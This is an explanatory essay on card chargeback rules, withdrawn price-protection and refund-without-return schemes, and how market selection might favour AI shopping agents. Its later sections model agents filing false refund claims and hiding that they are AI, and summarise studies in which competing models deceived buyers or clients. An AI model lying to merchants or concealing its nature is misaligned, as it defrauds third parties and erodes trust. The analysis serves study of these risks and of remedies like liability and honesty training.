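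Merchants also supply most of the evidence, and they have a financial reason to treat valid complaints as friendly fraud. According to Chargeflow, Visa monitors the data, and a merchant caught falsifying it loses access to one of the main routes for submitting past orders until the merchant, its acquirer or a service provider confirms in writing that the merchant has fixed the problem. This seems a mild penalty for falsifying evidence against a customer.

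The rule covers only claims that someone else used the card. If a customer says an order never arrived, the shop must still show that it delivered that order, and evidence of past orders is not enough. Some dishonest customers may therefore switch to complaints about delivery, so a fall in reported fraud would not prove that they had stopped making false claims.

### Mastercard's automatic rejections

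In October 2024, Mastercard introduced a similar programme, First-Party Trust, for domestic purchases in the United States. It extended the programme to Canada, Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia Pacific in June 2025, and to Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa in October 2026. The rest of Europe will follow in July 2027, a date IT Finanzmagazin's *Friendly Fraud* (2026) also gives.

Mastercard's *First-party trust program* requires three details instead of Visa's two. One must identify the device and another must concern delivery, such as a postal or email address. The third can be another detail of either kind or something else that identifies the customer, such as a login. According to *Introducing a New Powerful Way to Fight First-Party Fraud*, published by Mastercard's subsidiary Ethoca, the details must match two orders from the past 120 to 365 days that were not fraudulent.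 If they do, the issuer becomes liable and the dispute doesn't count towards Mastercard's limits on a merchant's chargebacks.

Merchants can send the data with every payment or wait until a customer complains. Sending it with every payment gives the bank more information when it decides whether to approve a purchase, but it also gives Mastercard the device and contact details of honest customers, most of whom will never dispute anything.

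Mastercard justifies the programme by saying that first-party fraud makes up 75% of the fraud that online businesses experience. If that share held for the 45% of chargebacks that merchants consider fraudulent, friendly fraud would make up about 34% of all chargebacks, well above Mastercard's own estimate of about 20% of disputes. The 75% may include attempts that never became disputes. Even if it doesn't, it would be a poor guide to how often a matching claim is false.

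If the details match, Mastercard rejects the chargeback automatically. According to Cray's account of Mastercard's May 2025 rules, an American issuer can file it again only if the card account is closed and the issuer has blocked it and added the card number to a Mastercard list of cards that merchants should keep. The issuer also needs either a notarised affidavit from the cardholder or its own statement explaining how the cardholder disputes the evidence.

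These conditions make lying harder but add little burden for a typical theft victim, who would want to cancel the card anyway. A dishonest customer has to give up a working card and perhaps swear to a false story in front of a notary, which many people would find harder than tapping a button in an app. The option of using the issuer's statement instead is important because US rules do not let a bank require a cardholder to sign a statement under penalty of perjury.

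Some honest people will still lose out. The issuer must file the second chargeback within 120 days of the purchase, so a cardholder who notices a theft in the fourth month may be too late. After the deadline, an issuer that accepts the claim must bear the loss itself. A parent whose child bought something may also have to cancel a card that was never compromised. Merchants can't use past orders to fight the second chargeback.

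### Why Visa's limits encourage refunds

Both networks also penalise merchants that attract too many disputes. Visa consolidated its schemes for doing this into one, the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, with new limits from June 2025. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for online and other remote payments:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

A merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or Asia Pacific is "excessive" if its ratio reaches 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The limit was 2.2% until April 2026. Acquirers have lower limits, which apply to the ratio across all their merchants. One level starts at 0.5% and a more serious one at 0.7%.

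Suppose a shop has 100,000 settled transactions in a month, with 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes. Its ratio is 1.6%, which is within the old limit but above the new one. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, by the payment processor Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 for each fraud report or dispute once a merchant has breached a limit more than once in 12 months. A repeat offender with these figures would owe $12,800 for the month.

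The shop can avoid the fee by refunding some customers. Visa excludes disputes that merchants resolve through its pre-dispute services before Visa collects the month's data. If the shop refunds 150 complaints about missing $60 parcels this way, it pays $9,000 and its ratio falls to 1.45%. The shop saves $3,800 even if all 150 customers were lying and it could have won every case.

Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026) points out that a dispute counts toward a merchant's VAMP ratio even if the merchant wins it. A $5 dispute also counts as much as one for $5,000. Merchants near the limit therefore have a strong reason to refund small claims without checking them, which makes false claims more likely to succeed.

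Merchants can also lower the ratio by using Compelling Evidence 3.0, because Visa excludes fraud reports that meet its test. Chargebacks911 says that since 18 April 2026 merchants have also been able to challenge fraud reports that never became disputes. This helps only with claims of card theft, so refunds remain the easier way to remove complaints about missing or faulty goods from the ratio.

Small shops rarely reach 1,500 cases a month, but their acquirers may still put pressure on them. Chargebacks911 gives an industry average of 57 chargebacks per 10,000 transactions, or 0.57%. An acquirer with that rate would exceed the 0.5% limit even before Visa added fraud reports. A shop with a ratio of 1% is within the merchant limit but raises its acquirer's average, so the acquirer has a reason to charge it more or drop it.

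The programme does protect some honest buyers. If a merchant dismisses valid complaints as friendly fraud, those customers dispute the charges with their banks, which raises the merchant's ratio. The merchant then has to treat customers better, stop selling the goods that cause complaints, or pay the fees. Because the ratio includes both valid and false complaints, merchants benefit from settling either kind.

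## Two protections that were withdrawn: price protection and refund without return

Merchants and card networks mostly tightened their protections without abandoning them. But most large American card issuers stopped refunding the difference when the price of a purchase fell, and China's biggest shopping platforms stopped making merchants refund buyers who kept the goods. Dishonest claims helped end the Chinese policy, although the claims that made the American one unsustainable were nearly all true.

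### Price protection, a refund few people claimed

Price protection is a card issuer's promise to refund the difference if the price of a customer's purchase drops within a set time. If a $400 television drops to $320 in that time, the issuer pays the customer $80. The customer doesn't need a complaint about the television or the shop.

Citi's version, Price Rewind, is the best documented. Linville (2013), then head of Citi's card business, wrote in *You Spoke, We Listened* that the bank had found a lower price for one in four registered items costing more than $100. The average refund was $80. But customers had to register each purchase on a website, and few did. Ryan (2015) asked two Citi cardholders about Price Rewind for *Why Does No One Know About Citi's Price Rewind?*, and neither had heard of it.

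Citi searched for lower prices itself, but customers of other issuers usually had to find the lower price, prove it and fill in a form. PYMNTS's *An API-Based Cure For Post-Purchase Blues?* describes a man who bought a blazer for $129, saw it for about half that a few weeks later, and spent two weeks getting $65 back from his card company. Startup Guide's *Earny* (2024) puts a typical claim at about 45 minutes of work. For someone who values their time at $25 an hour, a price drop of less than $18.75 isn't worth claiming.

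Issuers could afford price protection because so few customers used it. Suppose each cardholder could claim $100 a year for price drops. If cardholders claim 2% of that money, the benefit costs the issuer $2 per cardholder, but if they claim 20%, it costs $20, even if every claim is honest.

### Apps that claimed automatically

The man with the blazer, Dori Yona, co-founded Earny, which launched an app in May 2016 to do this work for customers. It scanned their email for receipts, checked about three dozen retailers and filed a claim when it found a lower price. Earny kept 25% of each refund, as did a rival app, Paribus. Paribus also claimed refunds for late deliveries (Worley 2017, *Apps that help find refunds after a purchase*).

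With Earny, a customer with a $24 refund would keep $18 for almost no work. Claiming it by hand would leave them about $5 better off after subtracting the value of 45 minutes of their time. The app made the biggest difference to small refunds, which people wouldn't have bothered to claim before. Worley's own refunds included $4 for a book and $6.17 for a board game.

The retailer Amazon was the first company to react. It began rejecting Earny's claims two days after the app's launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As apps make it easier to seek refunds, Amazon limits its reimbursement* (2016). Shoppers who asked could previously get the difference back if a price fell soon after they bought something. Amazon denied changing its policy, saying that it matched prices only on televisions and that its earlier payments had been exceptions.

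Card issuers had promised price protection in writing, so they could not call it an exception. Part of the card industry also encouraged the claims. Earny grew out of a Mastercard programming contest, and within about a year Mastercard was offering the service automatically to customers of several banks, including Citi and Chase. Mastercard estimated that Americans missed out on more than $50 billion in price drops every year. If Citi's customers accounted for 1% of that, it would be $500 million, about 27 times what Price Rewind paid in 2017. Many of those purchases would have been ineligible, but issuers had reason to worry about how much claims could grow.

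### What happened to claims at Citi

Citi published its refund totals for several periods, which makes it possible to compare monthly averages.

| Period | Refunds per month | Paid per month | Average refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early May 2015 | 5,800 | $180,000 | $31 |
| January to June 2016 | 20,600 | $504,000 | $24 |
| 2017 | 48,000 | $1.56 million | $33 |
| 2018 | 58,000 | $1.46 million | $25 |

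The 2015 figures come from Ryan and the 2016 figures from MileValue, a travel rewards site. The Points Guy's *Explosion in Claims Force Changes to Credit Card Price Protection Policies* (2018) gives the 2017 total, and One Mile at Time's *Citi Ending Price Rewind Benefit* gives the 2018 total. The number of refunds per month rose tenfold in about three years.

The apps can't have caused all of this, because refunds more than tripled between early 2015 and the first half of 2016, and Earny existed for less than two months of that period. Citi had also made the benefit more generous. In late 2013, it searched for lower prices for 30 days, paid up to $250 per item and ignored differences of less than $25 (Citi, 2013). By 2016, it searched for 60 days, paid up to $500 and refunded smaller differences too. The average refund that year was below the old $25 minimum, so many of those claims would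 have failed under the earlier terms.

Refunds then more than doubled again by 2017, when automated claims were spreading. An employee of a large issuer told Business Insider that growth across the industry was "explosive", according to The Points Guy. Citi didn't publish how many claims came through apps, so the timing is the main evidence that the apps caused the increase.

### How the issuers withdrew

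Citi first tried smaller refunds, announcing that from July 2018 it would pay no more than $200 per item, down from $500, and $1,000 a year, down from $2,500. It then postponed the lower annual limit until the end of the year, according to The Points Guy's *Citi Partially Delays the Devaluation of Price Rewind* (2018).

These caps were badly suited to automated claims. A customer receiving $25 at a time could collect 40 refunds before reaching $1,000. In 2018 Citi paid out slightly less than the year before but had to process over 100,000 more payments. It ended Price Rewind for purchases made on or after 22 September 2019.

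Chase removed price protection from most of its cards on 26 August 2018. The Points Guy blamed automated claims and asked why issuers had not set a minimum claim or limited the number per year, which would have spared them claims as small as 42 cents. Barclays ended its price protection in November 2019, according to Frequent Miler.

Discover dropped five other benefits in February 2018 but kept price protection, and someone familiar with the decision told Business Insider that customers liked it. Discover also required customers to phone before making a claim. An app could tell them when to phone but could not do everything for them, and this kept the benefit going about two months longer than Chase's. By autumn, Citi and Chase had cut back, and Doctor of Credit pointed out that Discover was now the obvious card for anyone planning to claim after the Black Friday sales. Discover ended the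 benefit on 31 October, a few weeks before those sales, although WSB-TV notes that it had earlier said price protection would stay.

### Popular, unpopular or too expensive

None of the three issuers publicly blamed the apps. Discover cited "prolonged low usage", and Chase said it sometimes had to retire "lesser used benefits", according to Consumer Reports. A Citi representative told The Points Guy that the benefits it ended in 2019 made up less than 1% of benefit use on its cards. Since Price Rewind alone made nearly 700,000 payments in 2018, Citi must have been counting at least 70 million uses a year, presumably including very minor ones.

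Customers seem to have cared little about such benefits. *What the Loss of Credit Card Price Protection Means for Consumers* (2018), published by Credit.com, cites a survey in which 52% of cardholders said they knew little or nothing about their cards' extra features. They were more interested in cash back, low interest and no annual fee.

A benefit that interests few customers can still be heavily used if a small group claims repeatedly. Earny said its average user received more than $300 a year. At $25 per refund, that is at least 12 claims a year, and fewer than 60,000 such users could have received all of Citi's payments in 2018. An issuer has reason to drop a benefit like that because it is expensive and does little to attract other customers.

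General cost-cutting also contributed. Issuers dropped travel insurance and extended warranties in the same period, which had nothing to do with Earny. Steele (2017), in an article updated in March 2020, interviewed an executive at a company that runs card benefits, who blamed rising claims on more international travel and stricter car rental agencies. A finance professor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that issuers were protecting their profits. Issuers might therefore have cut back price protection even without the apps, though probably more slowly.

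The case against resellers is weaker. Someone who bought stock to resell could claim on every item, but Citi's terms already excluded goods bought for resale. One reader of Doctor of Credit alleged that Discover customers were using implausibly low prices from dubious sellers to get a discount. That would be abuse, but an anonymous comment is poor evidence that it was common. Quartz's *The era of astronomical credit card rewards is waning* describes hobbyists who extract every benefit from their cards. They may well have been among the heaviest claimants, but they were using the benefit within its terms.

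A few issuers still offer price protection, with limits better suited to the problem. AwardWallet lists personal Capital One cards that pay up to $250 per claim but allow only four claims a year, so an ordinary customer can claim on a television but an app can't claim on every book. Navy Federal, a credit union, accepts only lower prices advertised in print, which an app searching the internet can't use. That rule keeps costs down by making the benefit hard for everyone to use.

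### Refund without return in China

Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform known for low prices, introduced refund without return in 2021. The policy began with perishable goods, according to TechNode, then spread to every category and became standard across the industry by 2023. Taobao, JD.com, Douyin and Kuaishou adopted similar policies.

Under these policies, the platform could refund a buyer without the merchant's approval, and the buyer kept the goods. If a buyer complained that a 30-yuan shirt was torn, the merchant could lose both the shirt and the 30 yuan. Several merchants told Nikkei Asia, in a report republished by KrASIA, that Pinduoduo monitored their conversations with buyers and issued a refund if it thought the merchant was being impolite.

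The policy had a reasonable purpose. Pinduoduo had a reputation for poor quality, and automatic refunds reassured buyers. They also punished merchants who sold bad goods or advertised falsely. Return postage can cost more than a cheap item is worth, so letting the buyer keep it avoids waste.

One merchant's experience suggests that the policy also led buyers to make claims they otherwise wouldn't have made. She sold the same boxes of make-up samples on Taobao and Pinduoduo but received more requests for refunds without return on Pinduoduo, equal to about 5% of her sales. Product quality can't explain the difference, but Pinduoduo may have attracted different buyers. Her appeals took seven to ten days and mostly failed.

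### How much of it was abuse

Some buyers were plainly cheating. Groups on social media charged $4 to $40 to teach people how to get refunds they weren't owed. Later, AI-generated pictures of damage made false refund claims easier to support.

The available numbers are much less clear. In a survey of more than 2,000 sellers by the research firm 100 EC, 8% said that around 80% of their orders had ended in a refund without return. Few shops could survive a year at that rate, so these sellers either exaggerated or misunderstood the question. Another survey, by the media company Yicai, reportedly found that 73% of requests happened on Pinduoduo, 39% on Taobao and 11% on JD.com. Those figures add up to 123%, so they are probably the shares of respondents who named each platform.

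Taobao said in late 2024 that it had been blocking more than 400,000 "unreasonable" requests a day since it tightened its rules that August. It used a model to identify "abnormal" customers, including people it suspected of returning too much. The total therefore depends on what Taobao considers unreasonable, and some of those buyers must have had real complaints.

Very few disputes reached a court. Chinese courts handled about 500 cases over refunds without return between 2021 and July 2024, peaking at 249 in 2023. The 2024 count covers only seven months, so disputes may not have been declining. Taobao said it blocked hundreds of times as many requests in one day as the courts had handled in those three and a half years. So little money was at stake in each order that suing made no sense for most merchants.

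Some sellers tried to frighten buyers instead, and honest customers faced threats because of what others had done. A woman in Hangzhou who had never asked for a refund without return received a parcel with a note threatening to sue her for about 2,000 yuan if she requested one without the seller's approval.

### Why the platforms stopped

In July 2024, hundreds of people gathered at a Temu office to protest against its refund policy. Temu is Pinduoduo's sister platform for overseas buyers. *Chinese e-commerce platforms to end refund-without-returns amid weak economy* (Yu and Roantree) reports that the market regulator and the commerce ministry then ordered the parent company, PDD, to revise the policy. *Why Beijing has put e-commerce sector's 'refund-only' policy and PDD under scrutiny* (Chen) reports that regulators summoned PDD's executives but did not penalise the company.

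Taobao had already begun giving merchants with good ratings more room to negotiate, and JD.com and Kuaishou followed. In March 2025, another Alibaba site, 1688, dropped the policy. On 22 April, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou all announced changes and asked for public comment, according to Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025).

Under the new rules, a buyer who wants a refund for a torn 30-yuan shirt without returning it must ask the seller, and Taobao said it would no longer intervene in such requests. The platform can no longer impose a refund without a return, but merchants can still agree to one, so *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (Fan, 2025) overstates the change when it describes it as the complete end of the policy. Yu and Roantree's sources said the government had set July 2025 as the deadline for the change.

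Caixin Global links the change to widespread abuse, while one of Yu and Roantree's sources said the government wanted to protect merchants during an economic slowdown. Officials were also campaigning against "involution", their term for competition so fierce that everyone involved loses. These motives overlap, since false claims are one way merchants lose money. But the economic motive would have applied even if every buyer had been honest, because a merchant with thin profits can't easily afford to lose both the goods and the payment.

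### After the change in China

False claims did not stop. Four months after the deadline, the buyer who sent the faked crab video still got a refund without returning anything. The seller made that decision, as the new rules intended. One case can't show whether such fraud has become rarer, but it probably has for claims that platforms used to approve without asking the merchant, because a buyer now has to convince someone who knows the product and stands to lose the money.

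Merchants still have reasons to give in, however. Zhang and colleagues found that merchants fear bad reviews, and that fear applies under either set of rules.

The change probably hurts honest buyers when they deal with a bad seller. Someone whose 15-yuan shirt arrives torn can no longer count on the platform to overrule a seller who refuses a refund. If posting the shirt back costs 15 yuan, many buyers will give up, and the seller will have less reason to improve. Buyers may gain a little if merchants no longer have to raise prices to cover false claims. The announcements included promises of better protection for merchants, but no way to measure either effect on buyers.

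### Why one promise ended sooner than the other

Card issuers withdrew price protection sooner because they were paying for it. Citi could see its costs rising and change its terms with a few months' notice, without anyone's agreement. Chase ended the benefit on most cards 27 months after Earny's launch, and Citi did so after 40. Once one large issuer cut back, the others had more reason to follow, because the heaviest claimants could move to another card.

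In China, platforms promised refunds without return, but merchants paid for most of them. Pinduoduo gained customers from the policy, so rising claims gave it little reason to stop. A rival that dropped the policy alone risked losing buyers to Pinduoduo. Merchants had a reason to end the policy but no power to do so. The announcements of April 2025 came about four years after the first version of the policy, and the largest platforms acted together only under government pressure.

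If platforms in China had reliably identified false claims, merchants would have lost less and fewer would have protested, although they would still have paid for every true complaint about a cheap shirt. Better fraud detection would have saved Citi very little, because the price of the book really had fallen by $4. The bank needed to limit the number of claims, which it never tried.

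## Which AI agents competition would favour when refunds are easy

Earny and Paribus claimed refunds on things their customers had already bought. An AI shopping agent could also choose the purchase, so it could save its user money either by making fewer mistakes or by getting more money back. If people keep and copy the agents that save the most, easy refunds will affect which skill spreads.

Easy refunds might simply let careless agents survive mistakes that would otherwise have lost them too much money. They might also favour agents that are good at claiming refunds, a skill that has no value where refunds aren't available.

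According to a broader argument about AI, markets push agents towards pursuing goals consistently because inconsistent agents lose money, for example by paying to swap one item for another and then paying to swap back. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen: agents correct themselves, their makers select for consistency, or consistent rivals outcompete them. Grace adds that nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Refunds should weaken them, because an agent that wastes money gets some of it back.

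That last step and the comparison that follows are both inferences. The comparison extends the two earlier models of false claims and care, using the same invented numbers, and is not a published finding.

### Three agents, with and without refunds

As in the earlier model of care, a $60 order goes wrong 4% of the time with $2 of checks and 10% of the time without them. Suppose each order is worth $10 to the user before any losses. Without refunds, a careful agent earns the user $5.60 per order on average, and a careless one that skips the checks earns $4.00.

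If refunds cover 80% of each loss, the careful agent earns $7.52 and the careless one $8.80.

A third agent is equally careless but also files false claims on 5% of the orders that went well. It feels no moral discomfort, and each claim costs it 50 cents of effort. If merchants flag 5% of false claims, and a flagged user loses an account worth $300, each false claim gains $32.50 on average. That adds $1.46 per order, bringing the total to $10.26. If merchants flag 20%, each false claim loses $12.50 on average and the total falls to $8.24.

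| Earnings per order | No refunds | 80% refunded, 5% of false claims flagged | 80% refunded, 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | $5.60 | $7.52 | $7.52 |
| Careless but honest | $4.00 | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| Careless, with false claims | $4.00 | $10.26 | $8.24 |

Ranking the agents by their value to everyone involved reverses the order in the middle column. Net of what merchants pay in refunds, the careful agent creates $5.60 of value per order, the careless one $4.00 and the false claimer $3.30.

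Modest differences in earnings can change a market if they persist. Suppose 99% of users start with the careful agent, and in each round every agent's share grows in proportion to its earnings. A careless honest rival that starts with the other 1% would reach half the market in about 29 rounds. The false claimer, starting from the same 1%, would take about 15. A round could be one update in training or a year of people switching apps, so these figures do not predict how long the change would take.

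Refunds also reward skill at claiming, even when every claim is true. If better complaints raised the average refund from 80% to 90% of each loss, the careless agent would gain 60 cents per order and the careful one only 24 cents, because the careful agent has fewer mistakes to claim for. The careless agent's lead would grow from $1.28 to $1.64. Refunds therefore reduce the loss from each mistake and also reward skill at claiming most in the agents that make the most mistakes.

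### What each kind of selection measures

Selection could work through training, users' choices, vendors' fees or imitation, and each of these measures something different.

In training, developers score an agent's attempts and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the money left after a shopping task, a refund won with a false claim counts as much as an honest one. *EvoEmo* (2025), a study that evolved AI negotiators to get the best price, found that this kind of selection carried "little to no inherent penalty" for how an agent got its result. Its seller agents turned to psychological pressure and mild deception, which were often easier to find through selection than good honest bargaining. But developers can also check honesty more easily in training than anywhere else. If the score comes from real refunds, they know only that a merchant paid, but in a simulated shop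 they know whether each parcel arrived and can mark down a false claim.

Users would compare agents by how much money the agents save them. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to want capable agents that know their preferences and act on them faithfully, and to judge agents by benchmarks and word of mouth. But an agent can be faithful to its user while lying to a shop. The user knows whether an order arrived but may never read the complaint the agent sent, and has a financial reason not to check it.

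In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. The trained models misrepresented products more often, even though they were instructed to be truthful. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the first, Llama won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. With the second, it won slightly fewer contests, and the share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

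Qwen's deception rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no gain in sales, so deception may not have been what persuaded shoppers. Their choices still failed to filter it out, even though they were the people being misled. A user whose agent lies to a merchant gets the money, so users' choices should be an even weaker check on false refund claims.

A vendor that takes a share of refunds measures only the money it recovers. Pine's *Simple pricing, pay only when it works* advertises an AI service that takes a commission, such as 20%, on refunds and other savings, and charges nothing if it fails. Pine's *Pricing & Billing FAQ* gives different terms. Customers pay for refunds and disputes with credits, and only some bill negotiations carry a percentage fee. Pine's customers make the original purchases themselves, so Pine cannot profit from choosing bad purchases for them.

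A vendor whose agent also did the shopping, and which took 20% of refunds, would earn 38 cents per order from the careful agent, 96 cents from the careless one and $1.39 from the false claimer. It wouldn't lose the $300 account if a merchant banned the user, so false claims would stay profitable for the vendor even when they cost its users money, at least until those users left.

Developers who copy a successful rival can see its popularity and perhaps its benchmark scores, but probably not its record of refund claims. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of copying. Twenty agents, all running the same Claude model with different instructions, answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds and earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the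 five most profitable agents.

In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units and computation was free, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the other market wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token they produced (a token is a short piece of text). Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewriting the instructions does not explain the fall.

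The second market resembles a protection that covers every mistake in full but makes the agent pay for its own checks. Nobody told the agents how they earned money, so they were not scheming. The experiment supports only the first half of the argument, that care disappears when mistakes carry no penalty, because its agents could not make claims. Pilgrim and colleagues also changed the fine for errors and the charge for tokens at the same time, so they can't say how much each contributed.

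### Why catching liars does not bring back care

Better detection affects only the agent that lies. Once merchants flag more than about 16% of false claims, lying loses money, and the same agent would do better by being honest. But the careless honest agent still earns $1.28 more than the careful one. All its claims are true, so even a perfect fraud detector would not flag them.

As in the earlier model, care becomes worthwhile again only if mistakes cost more. Either refunds must cover less than about 44% of each loss, or each claim must cost a little over $21 extra. A fee of that size would cut the average refund on a parcel that really went missing from $48 to about $27. Poor fraud detection would have the same effect as the fee if merchants wrongly flagged just over 7% of true claims, because honest people would then risk losing a $300 account.

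Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about financial firms, is free for consumers, but in 2025 it began charging the law firms and claims companies that bring cases for them. Those firms brought about 37,100 cases in one quarter of 2024 and 4,300 in the same quarter of 2025. Legal Futures' *Lawyers making "fewer but better" complaints to FOS* reports that the number fell further in the last three months of 2025, to 2,100, compared with 29,300 a year earlier.

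*Financial complaints from professional reps have 10% lower uphold rate* (Browning, 2025) reports that before the fee, the ombudsman upheld 26% of these firms' complaints and 36% of those consumers brought themselves. The firms' success rate has since risen, according to *FOS charging reforms reduce low quality complaints* by the BVRLA, a trade body whose members had received many speculative complaints. The fee therefore seems to have deterred weak cases more than strong ones. It may not explain the whole fall in complaints, since Legal Futures also reports a big drop in motor finance claims, which could have had other causes. The figures also don't show how many people with good cases gave up.

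A free allowance can protect those who rarely claim. The ombudsman gives each firm £2,000 a year before it has to pay, enough for about seven cases at £260 each. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, reached a similar design for AI merchants on a simulated marketplace. The platform sees complaints but not whether they are justified, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If it cuts a merchant's reputation in proportion to complaints, an honest merchant's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles near:

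reputation = 1 − (severity × rate of mistaken complaints ÷ recovery rate)

With a severity of 1, mistaken complaints from 5% of buyers and a recovery rate of 20% per round, an honest merchant ends up at 0.75. Yang and colleagues avoid this by ignoring complaints up to the level honest merchants normally attract.

A shop could treat buyers' agents the same way. Suppose it ignored claims on up to 5% of an agent's orders and charged the agent $26 for each claim beyond that. The careful agent, with claims on 4% of orders, would pay nothing and still earn $7.52. The careless one would pay $1.30 per order and earn $7.50. But shoes go wrong more often than books, so a careful agent that bought many shoes might exceed the 5% allowance.

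### Training agents to be honest

Developers can also train agents to avoid lying, however profitable it is. In the model, this training acts as something like moral discomfort. Discomfort equivalent to losing more than $32.50 per claim would prevent false claims even when merchants flag only 5% of them.

Instructions alone seem too weak to keep AI agents honest. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, AI merchants told to be honest still invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases under competitive pressure. They invented far fewer when lying reduced their sales and a reminder prompted them to reconsider after their reputation fell, which suggests that incentives changed their behaviour more than the instruction did.

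In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models from 2025 bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client model chose between bidders without knowing their real abilities. Even when nobody mentioned deception, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions. In the version that permitted deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often. Deceptive strategies also worked well on new tasks, where strategies based on honesty often failed.

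The agents revised their instructions only once and no population competed over generations, so the experiment did not test evolution in the sense its title suggests. Both studies also involve sellers, and both changed the models' inputs without retraining them. Honesty trained into a model could be harder to remove. A developer that chose such training would still give up $1.46 per order to a less scrupulous rival, so it would need users who value honesty or rules that apply to both companies. Honesty training also would not fix the careless agent, because that agent never lies.

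### Making the provider pay

If the company behind an agent had to repay false refunds, its profits would depend on the agent making honest claims. A company that takes 20% of each refund gains about $9.10 after costs from a false $60 claim. A 16% chance of having to repay the whole $60 would cancel that gain.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes, however, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Those terms cover what a provider owes its customers. A merchant that paid a false claim usually isn't a party to them, so it would need another legal basis to recover the money.

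*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that whoever can best prevent or control a risk should be responsible for it. Agent providers would be responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised and for failing to keep required logs, and riskier providers might have to post a bond or buy insurance. This could restore the incentive to be careful as well as honest if providers also had to pay for their agents' mistakes, because the company deciding how much checking to do would then bear the loss.

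Simulated markets provide some evidence in favour of liability rules. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI experts sold services to AI consumers who could not judge what they needed. Without a liability rule, experts with no stated objective always intended to provide the cheap service and charge the high price. A liability rule stopped experts from providing less than the consumer needed, and all the consumers then took part in the market.

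In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), AI sellers put up money that buyers could win by proving a product was not as advertised, which reduced deception by sellers. But a buyer's challenge succeeded only if the product really was worse than advertised, so the design ruled out profitable false claims. A merchant facing a claim about a missing parcel has no such test, and liability for false claims does little if nobody can prove which ones are false.

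### Many copies of the same agent

An agent's dishonesty could be easier to prove over many orders. Suppose a careless but honest agent files claims on 10% of orders and a dishonest one files on 14.5%. Over 20 orders, a user would average 2 claims with the honest agent and 2.9 with the dishonest one, a difference the merchant could easily attribute to chance. Over 10,000 orders, the expected totals are 1,000 and 1,450, and the honest agent's total would rarely differ from 1,000 by more than 60 through chance alone. A merchant that knew the usual rate could therefore identify the dishonest agent without proving that any particular claim was false.

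Agents copied from the same original are likely to share patterns of behaviour. In eight of the ten runs where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single one of the original 20. If a successful shopping agent spread in the same way, merchants that learned to recognise its false claims could reject them from all its users.

This works only if someone can link the claims. Ten thousand orders spread across a thousand shops leave each shop with ten, too few to show a pattern. A payment company sees orders from many shops. PayPal lists automated false claims of non-delivery among the risks from AI agents and monitors for signs of non-human behaviour. It decides disputes on whether the buyer authorised the payment and whether the goods arrived, and does not try to assess the AI's intentions.

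Agents may also hide that they are agents. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* argues that some will use ordinary browsers on customers' own devices, and that once merchants start detecting agents, attackers will imitate whatever passes as human. The law firm therefore advises against relying on telling agents from people, and recommends transaction limits, including limits for each agent provider. Selection could also make false claims harder to detect, since the agents that survived would be those whose claims looked most ordinary or stayed just below the level that triggers a check.

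*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that training an agent to be honest should lead it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. That disclosure would make it harder for a dishonest user to have an agent make risky purchases and then back out of those that turn out badly. Merchants may need to reward disclosure, for example with faster refunds, or selection will favour agents that stay anonymous.

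### Claiming everything the user is owed

An agent can profit from honest claims because people leave many valid refunds unclaimed. *Meet ClaimIt* (Erdun, 2026) describes an AI agent that watches purchases and asks shops for the difference when prices fall, much as Earny did with card issuers. ClaimIt plans to eventually file routine claims without asking the user to approve each one. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make many more tasks worth doing, because software can easily keep trying after repeated failures.

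Suppose one order in ten later drops in price by $15, and 80% of claims for the difference succeed. If each claim costs 50 cents to make, claiming would add an average of $1.15 per order. The careless honest agent would then earn $9.95 per order, close to the $10.26 the false claimer earned without these claims. But the false claimer could make the same lawful claims, so it would stay ahead in a contest decided by money alone unless merchants caught more of its lies.

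Outside the model, lawful claiming has a commercial advantage. A vendor can advertise it, publish its results and work with banks, as Earny did with Mastercard. A vendor that sells false claims has to hide what it does from merchants and probably from many of its users. A large company with a reputation to protect seems more likely to choose lawful claiming, but small vendors that can close and reopen under another name have less to lose.

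Lawful claims could still put protections at risk, as they did when price protection became too expensive for card issuers. An agent that buys carelessly but claims every refund it can could also succeed without anyone breaking a rule.

### The assumptions that decide the result

Whether the careless agent earns more depends on the cost of checking. An AI agent can probably read reviews and size charts for much less than the $2 assumed for a human buyer. If checking cost 50 cents per order and 80% of losses were refunded, the careful agent would earn $9.02 and the careless agent $8.80.

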